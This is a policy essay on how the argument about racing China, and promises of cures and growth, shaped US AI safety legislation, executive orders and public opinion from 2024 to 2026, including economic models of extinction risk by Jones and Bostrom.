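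In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers people who say that China makes any slowdown too dangerous by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He accepts the fourth claim of the China argument, that a Chinese lead would be very bad, but rejects the third as a reason to refuse all rules.

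Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but Anthropic continued its other research, so the delay probably shortens the lead by much less. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low. Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have paused pretraining at about that time anyway. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay barely helps China catch up, but it also adds very little time to make AI safe.

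Lifland mainly objects that Amodei expects too much from a slowdown at home. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

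Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. The two governments took a small step in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not limit how fast either side develops AI.

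## The China argument in Sacramento and Washington, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first major American bill on frontier AI safety to reach a governor's desk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

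The legislature passed the bill in August over the objections of most of Silicon Valley. Elon Musk supported it, and after some amendments Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most opponents focused on California. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and threatened the state's place as the industry's global hub. This argument didn't depend on competition with China, since companies could leave California for another state, such as Texas. OpenAI came closer to the China argument when it wrote to Wiener that AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should write the rules.

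Lobbyists in Washington were already talking about China much more. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI rules "pro-China legislation". Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favoured regulation changed their tone when he brought up China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that lobbyists use the argument because they see it working. They may be right, though a politician can agree with a wealthy investor in a meeting and still vote for regulation.

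Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024) does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, so it would burden harmless uses of large models and miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation. But he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto, but going by the message, the argument about innovation prevailed.

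### Two attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The committee presented the new version in a sheet titled *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. The revised measure offered $500 million for AI projects, less than $10 million a state if spread evenly. Only states that took a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

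The sheet warned that unless Congress acted soon, America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China". It did not explain how a state law would cause that. Most of the text was about Europe's "command-and-control policies" and the unfairness of letting one state set rules for the whole country.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the provision was clearly going to fail. The vote was still a heavy defeat for the China argument, which many senators accepted in general. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) interprets the vote as a rejection of preemption without federal standards to replace the state laws.

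The White House tried again three weeks later with its *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the country's lead. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain AI-related funds, but added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. It left agencies to decide which laws were prudent. The plan also called for research into why AI systems behave as they do, since their inner workings were "poorly understood", so the White House evidently did not think that winning the race meant ignoring safety.

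In November Trump asked Congress to put preemption into the annual defence bill, promising that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". Building America's Future, a political nonprofit funded by Musk and other donors, bought a national advertisement to support the plan. The advertisement claimed that China was winning the AI race and that "liberal states are to blame", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

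Some of the strongest opponents of preemption were Republicans, which made it awkward to blame liberal states. Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas all objected to it, and DeSantis called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". Nearly three dozen state attorneys general also wrote to Congress to oppose it. Congress passed the defence bill with provisions on military use of AI, but without preemption.

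Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them. At the signing, Cruz said that if China won the race, its values of "surveillance and centralized control" would govern AI (Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*). A president cannot repeal a state law, so Sanders and Schneier (2026) overstated the order's effect when they wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach* that it "neutered" the states' power to regulate AI. The administration has to persuade a judge to block a law, or hope that the state gives way to keep its funding.

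The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law. The law covers discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It might be a bad law, but it does not limit how powerful a model American companies may build, so it is only distantly related to a race with China.

### The states pass their laws anyway

California and New York enacted AI safety laws despite the China argument and the threat of lawsuits. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order.

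Both laws are much weaker than what safety advocates first wanted. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and Hochul negotiated New York's maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. The China argument does not explain all of this. In California, Newsom vetoed the first bill, citing its design and its effect on innovation, then asked a group of experts for advice that shaped the second. Companies also find it easier to accept a duty to publish a safety plan than liability for what their models do.

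By 2026 the leading labs were supporting such laws. In May OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports like those in California and New York. Axios' *3 big conflicts in race against China* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who called the approach "reverse federalism" because matching laws in enough large states would in effect create a national standard. Lehane also proposed a worldwide system for governing AI that could include China, a little over a year after OpenAI had cited China in support of every request it made to the White House.

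According to Axios, the labs support these laws because they can live with them and know how hard it would be to get a federal one. Their support still has some value, since companies that endorse a rule can hardly go on saying that it would hand victory to China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety plans, even as the federal government fought the states.

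The industry's remaining complaint is that state laws conflict. AI companies, startups and the Trump administration have argued that differing state rules would slow American firms while Chinese firms face one government. Cigarette companies won preemption in 1965 partly by warning Congress that conflicting state rules would cause confusion.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit. A startup that sells hiring software in thirty states may need thirty legal opinions, which a large competitor can more easily afford. But the frontier safety laws apply to a handful of very large developers, and laws that differ do not always conflict. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. A single federal rule would also end the patchwork just as well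 as having no rule. Dorsey accepts preemption if Congress passes the federal standards first.

### Twelve days in 2026

The China argument had its clearest effect on a voluntary proposal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump's officials had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security, but their statements changed noticeably after the announcement. They drafted an order under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models before release.

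Trump was due to sign it on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

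Other explanations circulated the same day. Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Trump also mentioned the jobs AI was bringing and said the order "could have been a blocker". Some people told reporters that several chief executives could not attend the signing (Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". The Washington Times (2026) relays reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. If the report about Musk is right, he opposed a voluntary review two years after backing a compulsory safety law in 2024.

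About six months after the advertisement from Building America's Future blamed state rules for losing the race, Trump cited winning it as the reason to avoid a federal review. The state of the race is not evidence for avoiding such burdens if a country should avoid them whether it is ahead or behind. A week before the cancelled signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had drawn a different conclusion from the American lead. He told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could do so only because the United States was ahead.

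Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was to the review period, during which developers could give the government access, which was cut from up to 90 days to up to 30. In the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", although some accounts describe them as coming before public release. Developers and the government together choose these partners, which receive a model early so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.

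Both versions said that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence. A company that thought the review would make it lose the race could have declined to take part, so the May objection looks very weak. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, give a stronger version, which is that a lab that cooperates releases its model later than one that does not, and that officials might not have enough staff for the work. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. With 90-day reviews, the government could have had to review all six at once.

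The fear that voluntary review would become mandatory was also reasonable. By December 2026, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill to require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's existing approach. If that is accurate, Sacks was right about where the policy was heading, and his phone call did not prevent it.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR, quotes the former White House lawyer Sean Cooksey saying that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The shorter review was still a real concession, since it could leave officials a third as much time to find dangerous flaws. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, said the signed version did "almost nothing to protect Americans",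 while Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called its voluntary nature a fiction.

On 29 September 2026, Trump announced a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

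The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, six months after cancelling a voluntary review over concerns about the US lead on China, the administration was asking companies to accept outside checks.

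The argument has worked better on Trump than on legislators, probably because he could act on it alone. The gas exporters of 2022 had a similar advantage with President Biden. Senators had to answer to governors and parents in their own states, and many Republican senators cared about states' rights as well as China. Trump did not need to win a vote, though he did have critics on his own side. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

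### Replies from both parties

In June 2025 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called the idea that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China a "fraud" spread by companies that wanted profit (Axios). He had met with AI companies and investors in Silicon Valley that March, and an aide said their message was that everything was worth it to beat China. Murphy concluded that the companies were mainly racing one another to market.

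"Fraud" is hard to prove, since some executives plainly believe what they say about China. Murphy's observation about the companies' rivalry is more useful. If each lab cuts corners because it fears the others, a rule that binds all of them eases that pressure without putting any of them behind its American competitors, though the pressure from China remains.

In reply, Dorsey accepts the goal of beating China but argues that a country wins by getting people to use AI, and that China can order its people to use it while America has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. In other research, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI with safeguards such as adequate regulation. The AI Action Plan itself listed distrust among the reasons important industries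 had been slow to adopt AI.

This was a shrewd argument to make to conservatives, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. People who tell pollsters they would trust a regulated product may not use it more once it is regulated. China's power to compel people does not explain why so many Chinese people say they like AI. Wide use is also only one meaning of winning, and more Americans using chatbots at work will not reassure someone who fears that China will build the most powerful military AI first.

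The day after Trump signed the June order, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, answered the China argument by citing China's own experience. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how developers in China must ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects before releasing it to the public. The model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly", which often means as the government wishes.

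These tests slowed Chinese companies at first but did not stop Chinese labs from catching up. Some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. Sheehan does not claim that regulation helped, and he thinks money, researchers and computing power matter far more than rules. His evidence supports the hawks' view that strict checks can delay companies by months, but it undermines their conclusion that such checks decide the race. Both versions of Trump's order imposed far less than Chinese companies already face.

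### Three bills in Congress

The China argument may have delayed rules the most in Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law. In 2024 Steve Scalise, who as House majority leader has great influence over which bills reach the floor, said that Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American technological dominance. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but the House had not taken up any of them by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so it might well have done nothing about AI even if nobody had mentioned China.

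The terms proposed for a federal law have since changed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal rules that would have suspended some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The suspension targeted state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

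By 4 December three bills were under discussion, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would do it:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
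|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |

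Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have mostly not addressed the China argument. None of the three mentioned China in the statements that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published with the bill's outline on 19 November. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and welcomed that the bill let Utah set its own safeguards. Beyer pointed to recent AI incidents and experts' warnings. AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer, so the sponsors could point to a domestic danger without having to debate the threat from China.

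They will probably need a better answer for the part of the bill that would let federal officials hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs that go into them. The China argument is much stronger against such limits than against an audit. Officials could loosen the limits if China came close, but they would have to know how close it was.

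The bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to become law. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after that.

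## Growth, cures and data centers: the promise of benefits

Apart from their arguments about China, AI companies and their investors say that AI will cure diseases and make people much richer, so slowing it down would leave people to die who could have lived. Coal companies made a similar appeal on behalf of the poor, but the electricity they pointed to already existed, while the largest benefits of AI are still predictions.

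In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", which Shin (2023) described in *Fortune* as a vision of shared wealth and enormous productivity. Four months later, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and his examples of what AI might fix ranged from car crashes to pandemics.

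The word "murder" makes sense only if going faster kills nobody. Andreessen believes that AI won't destroy the world, but anyone who thinks it might has to count the possible deaths from going faster as well as those from slowing down. Nobody lives by the standard that failing to prevent a death is murder, since it would also make it murder to invest in software when the money could have bought malaria nets.

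Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates and society gets the rest. That figure compares the inventors' profits with the gains to everyone who buys or uses the technology. It leaves out harm to third parties, which Nordhaus studied in his Nobel Prize-winning work on the economics of climate change.

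### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei makes a more careful version of this promise in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and guesses that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. More and cleverer researchers should therefore find such tools sooner. Cells and patients take time to respond, so he does not expect a century of progress in a single year, but he thinks it possible to cut cancer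 cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He is less sure about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, twice the rate several East Asian economies managed in their best decades. Sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years, though starting from his figure of about $2,000 a person, it would take roughly ten. He stresses that the scenario is "not what happens by default".

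Amodei also says he usually talks more about risks than benefits because he expects market forces to deliver most of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a great deal about the dangers. He worries too that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. His reasoning doesn't support Andreessen's conclusion, because if the benefits are coming anyway, slowing down only delays them.

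In a September 2025 blog post, "Abundant Intelligence", Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. He wrote that nobody wants to choose between the two, so the industry should build more computing capacity.

### The victims of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the deaths that delaying AI could cause. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI will eventually prevent nearly all of these deaths, and slowing it down by a year postpones that by a year, then the delay results in about 62 million deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented.

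That is a terrible number, but it is less than 1 percent of humanity. On a simple count of people now alive, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a year of safety work would cut it to 9 should want the delay, while someone who puts the risk at a hundredth of a percent should not. So the argument that people will die because of a delay is inconclusive without an estimate of the danger and of how much the extra time would reduce it.

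### Jones's trade-off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how long growth alone would justify using AI despite a risk of human extinction. He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure he admits is "completely made up".

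Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year. At a 1 percent annual risk, running the AI for one more year therefore carries an expected loss of about 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is worth accepting for a gain of 10 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the expected loss would be about 12 percent, and it would be best never to start.

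The cost also rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of another television. The best point to stop is where

v(c\*) = g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and c\* is the level of consumption at which to stop. The variable g is the growth rate with AI, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, society should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10.

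How soon v reaches that point depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying, which economists describe with a number called gamma. At a gamma of 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the last. At a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
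|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a gamma of 1, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for becoming 55 times richer. With a slightly higher gamma, meaning that extra money loses value faster as people get richer, it would accept only a one-in-25 chance. Much of economics assumes a gamma above 1, so the promised growth justifies far less risk than its size suggests.

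### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, humanity faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Jones then calculates the highest risk worth taking for three different prizes:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

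At a gamma of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little, because people soon have nearly all the satisfaction that money can buy. Halving the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, makes a much larger difference. Longer lives and extinction risk are both measured in years of life, so the gain from living longer does not shrink as people get richer.

The argument from benefits therefore depends almost entirely on the cures, so it matters a great deal whether they require the most dangerous kind of AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is a narrow tool that nobody expects to take over the world. Amodei thinks the big gains require AI that can run the whole research process. He may be right, but if narrower tools could deliver a good part of the benefit, a riskier system would add less, and less risk would be worth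 taking to build it.

Jones leaves out safety work and says it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model and found cases where pausing is best. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a separate modelling study, concludes that reducing the risk is worth paying for even when the risk is low, and that the world spends far too little on it.

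Bostrom's results favour AI much more strongly. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient who will soon die without a dangerous operation. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, everyone will keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as

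(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. The condition holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 percent risk. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He also counts only people alive today, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all later generations. If safety research makes AI less dangerous over time, he finds that the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps for decades.

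The paper makes no policy recommendation, and it lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads it as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent". Häggström is 58, so he could want the cures soon out of self-interest alone.

### Whose risk, and whose gain

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. Nobody has asked the eight billion people whom a superintelligence might kill, and no company could realistically get consent from each of them. Governments do impose risks on people who object, for instance by licensing nuclear power stations, but unlike companies, they answer to voters.

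The decision-makers may also be unusually willing to take risks. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, "they may not have the average person's risk tolerance". They also have more to gain, because a founder with a large shareholding becomes immensely rich if all goes well but loses no more than anyone else if everybody dies.

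Jones and Bostrom find that people who are badly off have good reason to accept more risk than people who are comfortable. Doubling an income means far more to a poor family than to a rich one, and a dying patient cannot wait ten years for a safer system. Safety advocates in rich countries should take this argument seriously, but it holds only if the benefits reach the people in whose name the companies take the risk. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort.

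Most safety work also probably doesn't delay the benefits by much. When a company holds back a new model for a month of testing, scientists can keep using the previous one, so they lose only a month of the new model's improvements. But if Amodei is even half right about medicine, a great many people whom AI could have saved would die during a ban lasting decades.

Medicine has long faced this trade-off. Clinical trials keep new drugs from patients who may die waiting, and Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in about two months, not nine. That complaint about slow testing is reasonable, but hardly anyone concludes from it that drug companies should sell any drug they think will work.

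### What the public expects

Americans largely accept the promise of medical benefits. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 people published by Anthropic (2026), 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, found that 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 19 percent expected it to be good for the economy.

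AI experts expect much more from AI than the American public does. In figures that Stanford HAI (2026) collected, 84 percent of experts and 44 percent of the public were positive about its effect on medical care. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. The experts know the technology better, which is a reason to take their forecast seriously, but they are also a self-selected group, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to make a career of it.

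The promise of growth has done so badly mainly because people worry about jobs. Growth of 10 percent a year requires AI that can do a large share of human work, and many people see that as a threat to their wages. In Anthropic's survey, 64 percent worried about job loss, which was the most common fear in every state. Annenberg found that 41 percent of workers worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Experts and the public are even further apart on jobs than on the economy. According to Stanford HAI, 73 percent of experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public.

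Hopes for medicine have not turned people against regulation either. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43 percent of those who expected AI's overall effect on the country to be very positive, though that group had perhaps ninety people. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44 percent included putting safety ahead of growth in their top three answers. Anthropic favours regulation, but the polling company YouGov did the fieldwork, and Annenberg's independent results are consistent with its findings.

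Public opinion of AI has not improved. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50 and 10 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September the labs were in "full panic" about public dislike and unsure how to show people the benefits. It added that most people still found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search.

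### A data center down the road

Data centers make the drawbacks of AI easier to see. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed building new ones in their area, 31 percent of them strongly, and 21 percent were in favor. Some opponents might accept data centers elsewhere, since the question was only about people's own area and residents often object to large industrial buildings nearby.

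In August 2026 Build American AI, an advocacy group with about $50 million in cash, announced a campaign to change such opinions. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The campaign was to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and expand as state legislatures prepared their 2027 bills, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The group promised that the United States could lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment, and said that new data centers and power supplies "must benefit communities first".

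President Trump, less conciliatory, wrote on social media that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", and promised lower taxes and plenty of jobs to those that accepted them. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* notes that states have given up billions in revenue through tax exemptions for data centers. The promise of jobs is also weaker than it sounds, because a data center takes many workers to build but rather few to run.

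Electricity bills are a bigger worry. Only 14 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs, and there was reason for doubt. The independent monitor of the largest eastern grid attributed more than $9 billion in extra costs for 2025–26 to data centers, whose demand had raised the payments that keep power plants available. But a data center that pays for its own lines and power plants can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the existing grid.

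Local governments had begun refusing projects before the campaign started. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data center, and that October Microsoft dropped a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. In 2026 the resistance reached Texas, one of the industry's friendliest states. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had promoted data centers, paused approvals for new grid connections until an audit was done and said companies must pay for their own infrastructure.

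Build American AI responded by praising Texas as a model, along with Colorado and Georgia. This was a sensible retreat, since making companies pay directly addresses the complaint about bills. But Georgia offers data centers tax exemptions, which is in tension with the group's argument that they bring in local tax revenue. The argument holds only if the remaining taxes, such as property tax, bring a town more than it spends on services for the data center.

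The promise of cures is of little use in local disputes over data centers, even with people who believe it. A town that turned down a data center would still have access to a cancer drug discovered with AI, while only the town that accepted it would have to live with the noise, the demand for water and the new power lines. A council can therefore hope for the cure and vote against the building without contradicting itself. The industry can fairly reply that if every council did this, nobody would build data centers and everyone would lose. That is a good reason to offer host towns something they would not otherwise get, such as cheaper power or a new school.

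## American voters and the AI industry's message in 2026

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also want stricter rules for AI companies. When pollsters have made them choose between the two, more have chosen stricter rules. The industry's wealthiest political network supported candidates in the 2026 midterm elections who would keep the rules light, but it rarely tried to persuade voters of its view of the race with China.

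### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent answered 6 or higher and 37 percent answered 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). The same share, 72 percent, rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND, which funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts, concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. That conclusion goes too far, because the question mentioned no trade-offs and few people would say they want their country to come second in an important technology.

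The public looks less eager in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Of those surveyed, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. The 43 percent isn't directly comparable with the 72 percent from a year earlier, because a score of 6 out of 10 is closer to "somewhat" than to "very". Adding the "somewhat" answers brings Pew's figure to 77 percent. Pew's more useful finding is that opinion varies widely by party and age. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent on the Democratic side. The share holding that view was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

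Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while only 12 percent think the United States is. Most experts would say the United States is ahead. So when the industry warns that China might overtake the United States, over a third of Americans think it already has. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead, which suggests that this worry is mostly about China in general.

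### Choosing between the lead and the rules

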